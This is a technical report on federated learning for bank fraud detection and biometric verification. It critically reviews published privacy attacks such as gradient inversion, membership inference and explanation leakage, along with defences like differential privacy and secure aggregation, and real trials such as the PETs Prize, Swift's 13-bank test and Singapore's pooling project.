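Tables of personal records make this search harder. A field such as occupation has a fixed list of values, so the attacker can't adjust it in small steps. It is also hard to tell whether a reconstructed record is right, whereas anyone can see whether a reconstructed photograph shows a face. *TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that gets around both problems. The attack gives every possible value of a field a weight, adjusts the weights during the search, and picks the value with the largest weight at the end. It also runs the search 30 times from different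 starting points and combines the results. A field on which most runs agree is probably right.

The attack was tested on about 45,000 US census records with 14 fields each, using a small neural network that had not yet been trained. A number counted as correct if it was close enough to the true value, within about four years for age. The guesses in the last column are based on how common each value is in the data.

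| Records in the batch | Fields TabLeak recovered | Fields recovered by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86.7% | 53.9% |
| 16 | 83.0% | 55.1% |
| 32 | 76.9% | 58.0% |
| 64 | 72.8% | 59.0% |
| 128 | 71.4% | 61.2% |

With batches of 128 records, the attack's accuracy was only ten percentage points better than guessing. But the attacker can tell which fields are more likely to be correct by checking where repeated runs of the attack agree. At that batch size, the quarter of fields with the most agreement were at least 93 percent correct, although some of them may be fields where nearly everyone has the same value.

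Vero and colleagues illustrate the danger by estimating that such an attack on American banks would expose at least 65 million people, a quarter of the adult population. The estimate treats a quarter of the fields as a quarter of the people, and it extrapolates from a test on batches of 128 to whole customer databases.

Larger models leaked more. With 32 records in the batch, the attack recovered about 90 percent of the fields from a network with three layers of 400 neurons, but did worse than guessing on a simple linear model. The linear model was also less accurate on some data, reaching 73 percent on a set of German credit records, compared with about 80 percent for the neural networks.

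Adding noise to the gradients also cut the share of fields the attack recovered, from 79.3 percent to 58.0 percent at one noise setting. That is the same as guessing, and the model's accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The researchers didn't clip the gradients, so the noise provides no formal differential privacy guarantee (ε). Noise also reduces accuracy most on rare classes, and the census task has no class as rare as fraud.

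### Larger batches and several local steps

A bank using federated averaging takes many training steps before it sends an update, which makes individual records harder to recover. The TabLeak attack still recovered 73.7 percent of fields after 40 local steps, compared with 57.7 percent for guessing. But the participant in that test had only 32 records, and the attacker knew their labels. A bank with 200,000 payments would mix over 6,000 times as many records into its update.

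Newer attacks recover some records exactly. Each neuron in a network's first layer is activated by only some records. If only one record in the batch activates a neuron, the gradient for each of that neuron's input weights is the matching field in the record multiplied by an unknown factor. The gradient for the neuron's constant term is the factor itself, so dividing by it recovers the record. For example, if the record is a payment of $420 by a 35-year-old and the factor is 0.02, the gradients for the two fields are 8.4 and 0.7. Dividing them by 0.02 gives 420 and 35.

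Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, extended this trick. Once the server has one record, it can calculate that record's share of the gradient and subtract it. This may leave another neuron with a single record, which the server can then recover. They tested the attack on smartphone activity records, which are similar to the motion data that verification apps collect. A server that only read the updates recovered every record in a batch of 64, 47.5 percent of a batch of 128, 11.5 percent of 256 and 2 percent of 1,024. The test used an untrained network and a single training step, and the researchers leave federated averaging to future work. In a related test, the attack recovered unusual records first. If the same happens with bank data, fraud cases and customers with rare characteristics would be the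 most exposed.

A dishonest server can extract data much more effectively. In *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the server sent out a model whose weights it had altered to separate the records from one another. It recovered all 2,048 income records of one participant within 11 rounds, and a mathematical test confirmed that each one was genuine. An earlier attack needed 20 rounds, and after four rounds it had recovered nearly 1,000 real records but also produced about 430 false ones. The new attack relies on the participant using all its records in one step per round and training whatever model it receives without checking it.

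The strongest evidence that the danger is smaller comes from attacks on image models. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) attacked modern image-recognition models under conditions closer to real use. They concluded that a server that follows the rules is unlikely to reconstruct pictures from such models, even when an update comes from a single image. They also cite evidence that participants can detect a server that tampers with the model. They did not test attackers who have a generator trained on similar pictures, and they leave open whether the conclusion applies to tables. Models that read faces or documents resemble the ones they tested, but fraud models are often small networks like those TabLeak attacked, so they may leak more even though their data looks less sensitive.

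Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the providers did not extend the project. The regulator has since become more favourable to federated learning, as long as participants assess the specific risks.

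### What secure aggregation leaves open

If ten banks each take one training step on 128 records and use secure aggregation, the server sees only a combined gradient for 1,280 records. At that size, a server that only reads updates recovered almost nothing from the smartphone data. The protection is weaker with few participants. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) found that a server could still extract patterns in the training data of shared language models from summed updates. A dishonest server that can separate 2,048 records from one bank could in principle do the same for four banks with 512 records each, though it wouldn't know which bank held which record.

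Secure aggregation also does not stop a participant from studying the shared model. *TimberStrike* (Di Gennaro, De Lucia and colleagues, 2025) showed this with decision trees, which are popular for tables of data. The shared files include each tree's questions, such as "Is the person under 60?", and statistics for each final group. In the first tree, with a standard starting value, each record adds 0.25 to one of these statistics, so a total of 1.75 means seven people. Another statistic shows how many of them had the condition the model predicts. An attacker might learn that seven people under 60 had not had a stroke, and later trees narrow down their other details.

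In tests with three participants, one of them reconstructed at least 73 percent of a stroke dataset, and up to 96 percent of its most important fields. The attack worked on five systems, including one in NVIDIA's FLARE that trains decision trees, although the simulated banks that used FLARE trained a neural network instead. With FLARE's trees, the attacker could reconstruct only the combined data and couldn't separate one participant's records from another's. Differential privacy reduced the leak but did not stop it, and made the model much less accurate.

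### Finding out who was in the training data

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It exploits models' tendency to fit the records they trained on better than new ones. Membership alone can be sensitive for a bank's customer. If a bank trained a model only on accounts it had investigated, anyone who learned that a customer's record was in the training data would know that the bank had investigated that customer.

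Researchers tested a form of this attack on financial data in *Training data membership inference via Gaussian process meta-modeling* (2025). They took all 492 frauds from the 2013 card data and an equal number of honest payments, and used 60 percent of these records for training. The attack correctly identified 37 of 40 groups of records from the training data and 33 of 40 groups that were not. Groups of payments are easier to classify than single ones, and the training set had only about 590 payments, so the model could fit them closely. The test also did not use federated learning.

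De Carvalho Bertoli (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, tested federated models with and without noise, using soybean gene data from a NIST exercise. The attacker was a server working with one of the four participants. By combining seven attack models, it could still detect membership at ε = 200, where a simpler attack had failed. The simpler attack's failure was weak evidence that the model was safe, because ε = 200 guarantees almost no privacy in theory. The data made the attack easier because there were very few records, each with 125,767 fields.

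One defence that doesn't use noise is to train a second model on the first one's outputs. According to *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, this typically cuts the attacker's accuracy to between 50 and 55 percent, where 50 percent is guessing. That average can hide large differences between people. An attacker with 55 percent accuracy might have a slight advantage for everyone, or might be certain about one record in ten and guess the rest.

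### TabLeak against money-laundering detection

In *DPxFin*, Kanagavelu, Nepal and colleagues (2026) ran TabLeak against a federated model for detecting money laundering. They divided about 5 million artificial transactions from IBM, including around 5,000 cases of laundering, among 5, 10 or 15 simulated banks.

Each bank clips its updates and adds noise. In the first round, the noise for each weight has a standard deviation equal to the clipping limit. The server measures how far each bank's update is from the average. In the next round, the closest 30 percent of banks add a fifth as much noise, the following 20 percent add half as much, and the others add the full amount. The researchers compared this method with training without noise and with training in which every bank adds the same amount of noise.

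| Method | Accuracy | Fields TabLeak recovered, 64 records per batch |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 92–94% | 92.9% |
| Same noise for every bank | 87–90% | Not reported |
| DPxFin | 89–91% | 58.5% |

The noise clearly weakened the attack and may have stopped it altogether. The study doesn't report how much guessing alone would recover, but transaction fields such as year, month and currency are easy to guess. In TabLeak's tests on census data, guessing recovered 59 percent at this batch size. The study also gives no ε, so the only evidence of protection is that this attack did badly. The banks closest to the average add the least noise, so their customers get the weakest protection, and the single attack result doesn't show how much weaker it is.

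The accuracy figures would not hold at a real bank. Kanagavelu and colleagues added artificial laundering records until they had over 7.5 million transactions, and then set aside a fifth for testing. About a third of the test transactions were therefore laundering, compared with one in 1,000 originally. At the original rate, a model that correctly classified 91 percent of both laundering and legitimate transactions would raise 910 correct alarms and about 90,000 false ones per million transactions.

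DPxFin also doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation, because the server needs access to each bank's individual update to set how much noise that bank should add.

### When explanations give records away

Banks have to explain some of their automated decisions to customers, and auditors want to know why a model flagged a payment. SHAP, a common method, divides a model's score among the input fields, so an unfamiliar phone might add 0.3 to a fraud score and an old account might subtract 0.1. These numbers depend on the records the model was trained on, so they can help an attacker work out whether a particular record was among them, which is called membership inference.

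Gul and Homayounvala (2026) measured this leak in *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, using 10,000 online transactions, half of them fraudulent, split among three simulated banks. They chose decision trees deep enough to memorise the training data, which made any leak easier to detect. The attacker studied 2,800 explanations, knowing which were for training records, and then had to identify which of another 1,200 were.

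Their proposed fix applies differential privacy to the explanations and leaves the model unchanged. It limits the length of each vector of SHAP values and adds random noise, with a stated ε of 1.2. For comparison, they also added noise to the model itself.

| Set-up | Attacker's correct guesses | Original top ten fields still in the top ten | Fraud detection (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 61.67% | 10 | 0.901 |
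| Federated | 51.58% | 10 | 0.899 |
| Federated, noise in explanations | 49.75% | 8 | 0.899 |
| Federated, noise in model | 49.92% | 7 | 0.504 |

Adding noise to the model made it useless. Its AUPRC was 0.5, which is what random ranking would score when half the transactions are fraudulent. Adding noise to the explanations left fraud detection unchanged, but replaced two of the ten most important fields with others. A bank could therefore give a customer a false reason for a refusal.

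The benefit of adding noise is much less certain than its downside. The attacker got about 619 of 1,200 guesses right against the federated model without noise, and about 597 with it. Random guessing would typically give 600 correct answers, plus or minus about 17, so the experiment can't show that the federated explanations leaked anything or that the noise helped. The leak from pooled data is far too large to be chance, with about 740 correct guesses. Gul and Homayounvala report only one run with noise, and recommend repeating it and testing attackers who adapt to the defence.

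The stated ε also looks too low. The researchers limit the Euclidean length of each list, but their type of noise requires a limit on the sum of the absolute changes across all 40 fields. If they scaled the noise to the length limit, the actual guarantee would be about ε = 15 for each explanation, and the total ε would grow as the bank explains more decisions.

The attacker in this test was unusually well informed, since a customer normally sees only their own explanation. An auditor or software supplier with thousands of explanations is a more realistic threat. A bank could limit the risk by giving customers the main reasons in words and showing the exact numbers only to the few people who need them.

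### Participants who send bad updates

A participant can also attack the shared model through poisoning, which means sending an update designed to make the model worse or make it ignore a certain kind of payment. A bank might do this if criminals had bribed an employee or broken into its systems. Poisoning can also help attackers learn what is in the training data. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, describes attackers who insert crafted records into that data and watch how the model's errors change to work out which other records are there.

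Poisoning may be less effective in practice than early experiments suggested. Valadi and colleagues cite a re-evaluation in which several attacks that had seemed highly effective did much less damage under realistic training conditions.

Secure aggregation makes poisoning harder to detect because the server can't inspect individual updates. A system like DPxFin can give less weight to updates far from the average, but it needs access to each one. This weighting can also penalise an honest bank whose customers face a type of fraud that the other banks have not yet seen, although learning about such fraud is a main reason for training together. Clipping limits how far one bank can move the model, but under basic secure aggregation the server can't check that each bank has clipped its own update.

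## Competitions and trials with banks

In most of the simulations and attacks, one research team chose the data, built the system and judged the result. The UK-US Privacy-Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenges split these jobs among different people. The two governments opened the contest in July 2022, with a combined prize pool of $1.6 million, and presented the winners in March 2023. One track covered financial crime and the other pandemic forecasting. The contest was probably the first large test of federated learning on payment data in which outsiders set the task, ranked the entries and tried to break them.

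### The task and the judging

Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, created synthetic payments for the financial-crime track with BNY Mellon, Deutsche Bank and the company MOSTLY AI, according to Innovate UK's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenges winners*. In the scenario, a payment network held the payment records. The banks held their customers' names and addresses, and a flag on each account that could mark it as suspicious. Teams had to train a model to detect anomalous payments without exposing the banks' data to the network.

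Visa Research, one of the teams, observed that the flag was the only extra field the banks held. Much of the contest was therefore about letting a network learn from one yes-or-no column without seeing it. This is a narrower problem than in the simulations with five or ten banks, where every bank had its own payments to learn from.

DrivenData, a company that hosts data-science competitions, ran the US contest, which Qi describes in *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge*. Teams submitted working code, plus an unprotected version trained on pooled data for comparison. DrivenData ran the code on its own system, dividing the data among different numbers of participants. The judges measured accuracy by AUPRC and also considered privacy, speed, and how easy the system would be to deploy. Seven teams submitted complete entries on financial crime. The judges chose four, and independent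 "red teams" then spent two and a half weeks attacking them with full access to the code. The results counted towards the final ranking.

Every top US entry used differential privacy, and most added cryptography. The winners still found quite different ways to use the banks' data.

| Team | Result | How the banks' data reaches the model | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet Pets | US, first | Software encodes it and adds it to the network's payment records | Decision trees |
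| PPMLHuskies | US, second | The network sends encrypted queries to banks | Neural network |
| ILLIDAN Lab | US, third | Banks share encrypted, noisy features | Decision trees |
| Visa Research | US, special recognition | Cryptography selects between two precomputed results | Neural network |
| Starlit | UK, joint first | A third party collects noisy flags | Decision trees |
| University of Cambridge | UK, joint first | Banks send masked messages whose masks cancel | Neural network |

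### Scarlet Pets and Starlit

Scarlet Pets, a team from Rutgers University, built software that extracts features from the banks' account records, encodes them in a protected form and attaches them to the network's payment records. The network then trains a classifier on the enlarged records by itself. It can later train a different model without more computation by the banks or further loss of their customers' privacy.

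The team wrote in NIST's *US-UK PETs Prize Challenge* that there was "no significant drop in accuracy" compared with training on pooled data. Neither NIST's summary nor Qi's gives the AUPRC scores behind the ranking, so outsiders can't tell how close the entries were or how much performance each team lost by protecting privacy. *Privacy-Preserving Membership Queries for Federated Anomaly Detection*, by the second-placed US team, reports that private queries to the banks significantly increased precision and recall, which is some evidence that the banks' data was useful.

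Starlit has each bank send noisy flags to a third party, which then builds decision trees together with the payment network. This is faster than having the network train with every bank at once, because only two participants do the training however many banks join. Each bank sends its message independently, so one bank dropping out doesn't stop the others. Abadi and colleagues contrast this with the Cambridge entry, in which a single missing bank leaves masks that don't cancel. They also criticise Visa Research for assuming that a bank never lets a flagged customer send money, when real banks often watch a suspicious account without freezing it. Abadi and colleagues were competing against both teams, but their criticisms concern how the systems are built and are easy to check.

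The third party is also Starlit's weak point. It receives the flags under random transaction numbers, and the payment network knows which payment each number belongs to. If the third party and the payment network combined their records, they would learn which customers each bank suspects, because the noise at the chosen ε of 10 would hide almost nothing. The security proof covers only what each party can learn on its own.

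### Starlit's scores

Abadi and colleagues tested Starlit on about four million synthetic payments between 50 institutions over roughly a month, and about 500,000 bank accounts. They set aside another 700,000 payments for testing. The model used seven features of each payment, such as its amount and how often the sender paid that recipient, plus four yes-or-no values from the banks. Training took 1 to 2.8 hours, depending on the settings.

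| Change from the standard settings | AUPRC | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 1.1 |
| Train on all payments instead of 40 percent | 0.58 | 2.2 |
| Raise a second sampling rate from 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Turn the second kind of sampling off | 0.47 | 2.8 |
| Let each tree ask five questions in a row instead of three | 0.65 | 1.1 |

The best score came from deeper trees, which took almost no extra time. Abadi and colleagues write that Starlit beats the baseline at this setting, but the baseline is a run with shallower trees. The comparison shows that deeper trees help, not that privacy protection doesn't lower the score or that the banks' data improved the model. To measure how much the banks' data helps, they would need to compare Starlit with a model trained on the network's records alone, with trees of the same depth.

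The sampling results are also odd. Raising the second sampling rate improved the score a lot, but turning that sampling off, which let the model see more payments, returned the score to its original level. Chance differences between runs may explain part of the spread. If so, a gap of 0.1 between two settings means little.

### Why false flags do the most damage

Starlit hides the flags with randomised response, which normally reverses clean and suspicious flags with equal probability. Abadi and colleagues also tried unequal probabilities at the same ε, and found that even a slightly higher chance of falsely flagging a clean account hurt the model significantly. They attribute this to the large share of accounts that have no flag.

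The definition of differential privacy makes the effect stronger. At ε = 10, a clean account may report "clean" at most 22,026 times as often as a suspicious one does. Ordinary randomised response already uses the whole of that allowance. If a bank wants to wrongly clear suspicious accounts 10 percent less often, clean accounts must also report "clean" 10 percent less often, so a tenth of them end up with a false flag. For a bank with 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are suspicious, the best possible results are:

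| Version, at ε = 10 | Real flags kept | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary randomised response | Nearly all 1,000 | 4 or 5 | 99.6% |
| Clean flags reversed 10 percent less often | 900 | 4 | 99.6% |
| Suspicious flags reversed 10 percent less often | Nearly all 1,000 | 9,900 | 9.2% |

The last version saves less than one real flag and makes the column nearly useless. A bank that considers missing a suspect the worse mistake might well choose it. Abadi and colleagues suggest a way around the problem, a cryptographic vote that reveals only whether enough banks have flagged a customer. The banks might then not need to add noise, but the researchers have not yet worked out whether the vote would still work if a bank dropped out.

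### What the attackers found

The winning US red team, ETH SRI from ETH Zurich, included Vero and Balunović, who had worked on the TabLeak attack. The team reasoned that any good entry had to protect the banks' flags, so it tried to recover those flags. In NIST's summary, the team reports "highly generalizable attacks with near-perfect accuracy". Innovate UK says the red teams were meant to confirm that nobody could reconstruct sensitive data from the entries, but the attackers seem to have reconstructed the most sensitive column.

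The summary doesn't name the entries that leaked, so it is unclear whether Scarlet Pets was among them. It also doesn't explain how the attacks worked. A system with differential privacy could leak its flags in at least three ways, including through a high ε. A value like Starlit's 10 allows an attacker to become nearly certain about a flag.

The guarantee may also cover the trained model but not its predictions. In Visa Research's design, the payment network computes two outputs for each payment, one for each possible flag, and a cryptographic protocol picks the right one without revealing the flag. If the two outputs differ and the network sees the chosen one, it can tell which flag the bank supplied. Cryptography can't prevent this, because a prediction that depends heavily on one person's flag reveals it, just as a useful face match reveals whether two templates belong to the same person.

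The third is a programming mistake. Anthony Cardillo, who came second as a one-person red team, wrote that differential privacy and encryption are sound but that teams can implement them incorrectly. He read the source code looking for small errors. A bank buying such a system would need someone to check the code in the same way, because a correct proof in the documentation doesn't show that the software matches it.

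ETH SRI found that the pandemic track entries it examined were not very useful and did no better than models that participants trained locally with more privacy. The result concerns disease forecasts, but a fraud consortium should make the same comparison before it considers encryption.

### Swift's trial with 13 banks

DrivenData executed all the code in the prize challenge, so no bank had to run anything. Swift (2025) announced in *Swift-led experiments reveal blueprint for collaborative fraud defence using AI* that it had worked on its own trial with 13 banks, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo, and with technology companies such as Google Cloud.

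In one experiment, banks used privacy-enhancing technologies to check intelligence on suspicious accounts in other countries. This doesn't require a shared model and could warn a bank about a recipient before the bank releases a payment. In the other, the banks combined such technologies with federated learning on ten million artificial transactions. According to Swift, the shared model was "twice as effective" at identifying known fraudulent transactions as models trained on a single institution's data.

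The announcement gives no precision, recall, false-alarm rate or ε, so the claim is hard to interpret. If "twice as effective" means the model caught twice as much fraud, the single-bank models must have caught at most half of all fraud. A shared model could also catch more fraud just by raising more alarms. The comparison may have the same weakness as the NVIDIA study by Roth and colleagues, in which models trained by single banks were tested on types of fraud missing from those banks' data.

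Swift has an interest in a good result, because it sells fraud-detection services to banks and would be a natural operator for a shared system. Still, 13 banks took part in the same test, an achievement that no simulation can match. Because the transactions were artificial, the trial could not test whether the banks' lawyers and security staff would accept the arrangement for real customers.

Swift planned to add more participants and then start a second phase with real transaction data, but gave no date. Earlier work on real institutions' problems includes a 2022 study of federated learning for detecting fraudulent transactions in Japanese banks, cited in the survey *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024).

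### Project Aurora and the case for pooling

Federated averaging can miss scams and money laundering that pass through more than one bank. Suppose a victim sends $20,000 to an account at Bank A, whose owner forwards it in four parts to someone else's account at Bank B, and that person sends the total abroad in one payment. Bank A sees one payment in and four out, and Bank B sees four in and one out. Each pattern might look innocent. Averaging the two banks' models doesn't help much, because each bank trains only on its own part of the chain.

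Project Aurora, run by the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, tested several ways to look at the whole chain. Effendi and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Graph-Based Machine Learning with Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, describe it as a proof of concept that combined privacy technologies with machine learning and network analysis. The project compared what analysts could detect from separate, national and cross-border payment data. The best performer was a centralised cross-border approach that pooled the data in encrypted and noisy form, using homomorphic encryption and local differential privacy.

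Effendi and Chattopadhyay's experiments also suggest that information about links between accounts helps detect laundering. Adding features that describe the payment network improved the F1 score by 8 percent on a dataset where laundering cases were realistically rare. However, their system trains on unencrypted data and encrypts only the records it checks afterwards. It would protect a bank's later queries, but the consortium would still need training data that is acceptable to expose.

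### Singapore pools real payments

In May 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) announced a trial with five banks, the government's technology agency and the police to detect scams with machine learning. The banks pool real past transactions in a secure environment provided by MAS. Singapore already had COSMIC, an MAS platform on which banks share information about suspected money laundering and terrorist financing.

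MAS's statement, reproduced in full in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Collaborates With Banking Industry To Harness Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists several safeguards. Hashing the account numbers means only the contributing bank can identify the real ones. Only authorised staff can use the data, under continuous monitoring, and the organisers will delete all of it when the trial ends.

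The hashing involves a trade-off that the statement doesn't explain. If each bank hashes account numbers with its own secret key, the same account looks different in each bank's records, and nobody can follow money from one bank to another. If all five use the same key, the links remain, but anyone with the key can hash every possible account number and look for matches. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, which a single graphics processor can try in seconds. The organisers could avoid this by giving the key only to a separate party that does the hashing and never sees the payments.

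Even perfect hashing leaves the payment details readable. Someone who knows that a colleague paid $1,284.50 on a certain afternoon could find that row and read the other payments from the same hashed account. Access restrictions therefore protect customers more than hashing does, and they have to hold for as long as the data exists, as the IDScan.net case showed.

The promise to delete all the data is the strongest safeguard, and it is a form of data minimisation. However, MAS did not say in its statement what happens to the models trained on that data. A permanent system could not make the same promise, because it would constantly need recent payment data. It would have to limit how long it keeps each payment record.

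The trial was still running in November, when Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister and chairman of MAS, discussed it at a financial technology conference. *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing* (Chiang, 2026) reports that he argued no bank can stop scams if each "sees only its part of the transaction chain". MAS will begin a design study in early 2027 to plan a shared system, including who governs it. Chiang's report includes no results from the trial, so MAS is planning the system before there is public evidence from it.

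### Gaps between the trials

Each of these projects has something that the simulations lacked, but none has all of it.

| Project | Participants | Data | Attackers | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize challenge | Research teams, with outside judges | Synthetic payments | Yes, with full access to the code | Rankings; Starlit's AUPRC of 0.47 to 0.65 |
| Swift | 13 banks | Ten million artificial transactions | None mentioned | "Twice as effective" |
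| Singapore | Five banks, MAS, a government agency and the police | Real past transactions | None mentioned | None so far |

None of the projects has published a comparison with the fraud systems banks already use, or the number of false alarms staff would have to investigate. They also didn't check anyone's identity, since the records were payments, account details and flags.

Singapore is in the best position to answer the main open question about payments, which is how much fraud banks miss by keeping their data apart. Its organisers hold real transactions from five banks in one place. They could split the transactions by bank, train a federated model on the parts, and compare how much fraud it and the pooled model catch at the same number of alarms. The test would need no new customer data, but MAS would have to run it before deleting the data it has.

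## Experiments that train face and behaviour models without pooling data

Researchers have also tried to train the models behind the identity check, for face recognition, liveness detection and behaviour, without pooling data. The evidence is strongest for face recognition, where a customer's phone usually holds pictures of only one enrolled face and so has no others to compare it with. Fraud detection doesn't have this problem, because every bank has both honest and fraudulent payments.

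### Why plain averaging fails on phones

Software that trains a face-recognition network keeps a list of numbers, called a class embedding, for each person in the training data. For each picture, it adjusts the network so that the picture's template moves towards the class embedding of the person shown and away from everyone else's. A class embedding therefore ends up close to the person's average template.

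A phone that holds only its owner's pictures can train a network to match those pictures to each other, but not to distinguish the owner from other people. The easiest way for the network to match them is to give every picture the same template, which makes it accept any stranger. Sending each phone other people's class embeddings would fix the training, but it would also give out thousands of people's templates.

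Aggarwal, Zhou and Jain (2021), in *FedFace*, measured this collapse and proposed a method to avoid it. They first trained a network centrally on 9,000 people from a public set of web photographs, then simulated 1,000 phones, each holding pictures of one additional person. FedFace adds three steps to federated averaging.

1. In the first round, each phone averages the templates of its owner's pictures to get a starting class embedding.
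2. The phone trains the network to bring its owner's templates closer to the class embedding, adjusts the class embedding too, and sends it to the server with the network weights.
3. After averaging the weights, the server pushes apart any class embeddings that are too close together, and sends each phone its own one back.

| Training | Accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild | Genuine matches accepted on IJB-C |
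|---|---|---|
| 9,000 people, no phones | 99.15% | 84.78% |
| Plain federated averaging | 68.88% | 14.04% |
| FedFace | 99.28% | 88.21% |
| Pooling the phones' pictures | 99.32% | 88.76% |

IJB-C is a harder collection of photographs and video frames. The last column uses a threshold that accepts one stranger in 1,000. On that measure, FedFace achieved about 86 percent of the improvement from pooling. Without the server's pushing step, the figure fell to 25.4 percent.

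The test used a threshold ten times looser than NIST's, and its pictures were web photographs, with selfies left for future work. FedFace also added only 1,000 people to the 9,000 whose pictures the researchers had already pooled, so a company using this method would still need a large central set of faces to start with. Aggarwal and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew one such set, which included people who had not consented.

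### What each phone still sends

FedFace keeps the pictures on the phone, but in every round the server receives the class embedding, which is in effect the owner's face template and almost as sensitive as the pictures. Secure aggregation can't hide the class embeddings, because the server must have each one separately to measure the distances between them. The server ends up with 1,000 templates, which a thief could try to turn back into faces. Storing these templates adds little risk at a bank that already has its customers' templates, but it would defeat the purpose of matching faces on the phone.

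Later methods try to avoid this. *IPFed* (2024) describes a method in which each phone picks a random class embedding that it never changes or sends. When Aggarwal and colleagues tested fixed random embeddings, the network accepted only 69.3 percent of genuine matches on IJB-C, which was worse than before it was trained on the phones. In *FedHide* (2024), each phone sends a substitute made by mixing its class embedding with similar ones. The protection depends on the mixture, because a substitute too close to the original would still match the owner.

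Another approach gives each phone its own version of the network. *FedFR* (2021) trains a general network and a personal one for each participant without sending out private pictures or templates. *Federated Learning for Face Recognition via Intra-subject Self-supervised Learning* (2024) argues that FedFR was tested with too few participants, each holding pictures of several people. It simulated 10,000 participants, each holding pictures of one person, and reports better results than earlier federated methods.

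### Companies that each hold many faces

A bank has thousands of customers, so a network trained on their faces doesn't collapse. But each bank trains the network to tell apart only its own customers, so customers of different banks may get similar templates. Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Federated Learning Face Recognition via Privacy-Agnostic Clusters*, simulated four companies with 7,000 people each. The companies shared the network but kept their class embeddings private.

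The researchers then let the companies share a little more. In each of ten rounds, every company finds the largest group of people with roughly similar class embeddings, averages those embeddings, adds noise and shares the result. The other companies train their networks to keep their own customers' templates away from that noisy average. The table gives the share of genuine matches accepted on IJB-C at NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000 for two standard training formulas, CosFace and ArcFace.

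| Training | CosFace | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Federated, network only | 70.16% | 60.98% |
| Federated, with noisy group averages | 73.72% | 71.24% |
| Federated, with exact group averages | 73.73% | 71.66% |
| Pooled | 83.20% | 79.74% |

Even with the group averages, federated training scored 8 to 10 percentage points lower than pooled training. The gap might be smaller between real banks, because each simulated company had people from only one of four racial groups.

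The noise itself lowered performance by at most 0.4 points. Meng and colleagues set ε at 1 per round, or 10 in total, and required each group to have at least 512 people, so no individual affects the average much. In one example with 1,773 people, their formula gives noise with a total length of about 0.11, while the average has a length of at least 0.27. A single template has a length of 1, and protecting it at the same ε would take noise with a length of about 200.

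But the stated ε covers only the group averages. The companies also send their network weights in every round, without noise, so the guarantee doesn't limit what the finished network reveals. The proof also wrongly assumes that replacing one person leaves the rest of the group unchanged. The software picks the largest group, and replacing one person can change which group that is.

Federated training came closer to matching pooled training in a medical study. *Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* (2025) reports that a federated model kept at least 90 percent of the pooled model's performance in every setting tested, including very uneven splits of the data. This result is more encouraging for liveness detection than for face recognition, because several hospitals can have patients with the same syndrome, whereas most of a bank's customers won't appear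 in another bank's data.

A supplier such as Entrust has less need for federated learning, because it already receives selfies from the customers of many banks. If a supplier says it uses the technique anyway, the bank should ask how many participants train the model, how its error rates compare with those of a model trained on pooled data, and exactly what each participant sends.

### Liveness detection

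Liveness detection suits federated learning better because every company sorts pictures into the same two categories, genuine and fake. The companies differ in the fakes they have collected, and one may have mostly printed photographs while another has mostly masks.

*Federated Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2020) introduced a way to train models without pooling data to detect presentation attacks, in which someone holds a photo, screen or mask up to the camera. Companies and research institutions with pictures of different people and attacks each train on their own pictures and share only their models. Users contribute no training data. *Federated Generalized Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2021) extends this design. *Federated Test-Time Adaptive Face Presentation Attack Detection with Dual-Phase Privacy Preservation* (2021) also lets the model adapt after training, when people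 use it. *FedSIS* (2023) divides the network between the participants and a server.

These are research prototypes, so they are weak evidence of how well verification companies could share what they know about attacks. Presentation attacks also don't include prepared videos that attackers feed directly into the software. Adding differential privacy would probably weaken detection of new attacks the most, as it does with rare frauds.

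### Typing and touch

There is even less evidence on behaviour models. *TempCharBERT* (2024) adapts a language model to recognise people by their typing, and includes a federated simulation with 100 participants, 10 of whom train in each round. This simulation on a researcher's computer differs greatly from training across millions of phones, each with one typist.

Touch research has a more basic problem: too few participants. *FBAN* (2026), a method for checking touch data while it stays encrypted, uses two public datasets, the larger of which has only 470 people, all iPhone users. A federated test on that dataset with one person per phone could simulate at most 470 phones. The typing data used for TypeNet covers far more people, so it would allow a much larger test.

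A company may not need its customers' data for training, because recognition networks can compare people they were not trained on. It could train a network on paid volunteers and then use it on its customers.

### Noise on pictures

In theory, matching at NIST's error limits needs an ε of at least 9.2. One objection is that added noise might partly cancel out and leave matching intact. Researchers have tested this by adding noise to the picture, the template and the final score.

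*Privacy Preserving Face Recognition Utilizing Differential Privacy* (2020) presents an early method that represents each face as a combination of standard face patterns and adds noise to the amount of each pattern. Ji, Wang and colleagues reran this method at ε = 5 in *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition with Learnable Privacy Budgets in Frequency Domain* (2022). The method accepted only 6 percent of genuine matches on IJB-C, compared with 93 percent for an ordinary network.

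Their own method seems to do far better, accepting 91.2 percent at a stated ε of 0.5. It splits the picture into fine and coarse detail, much as JPEG compression does, and removes the component that holds most of what people see. It then adds noise, using less where the recognition network most needs the detail.

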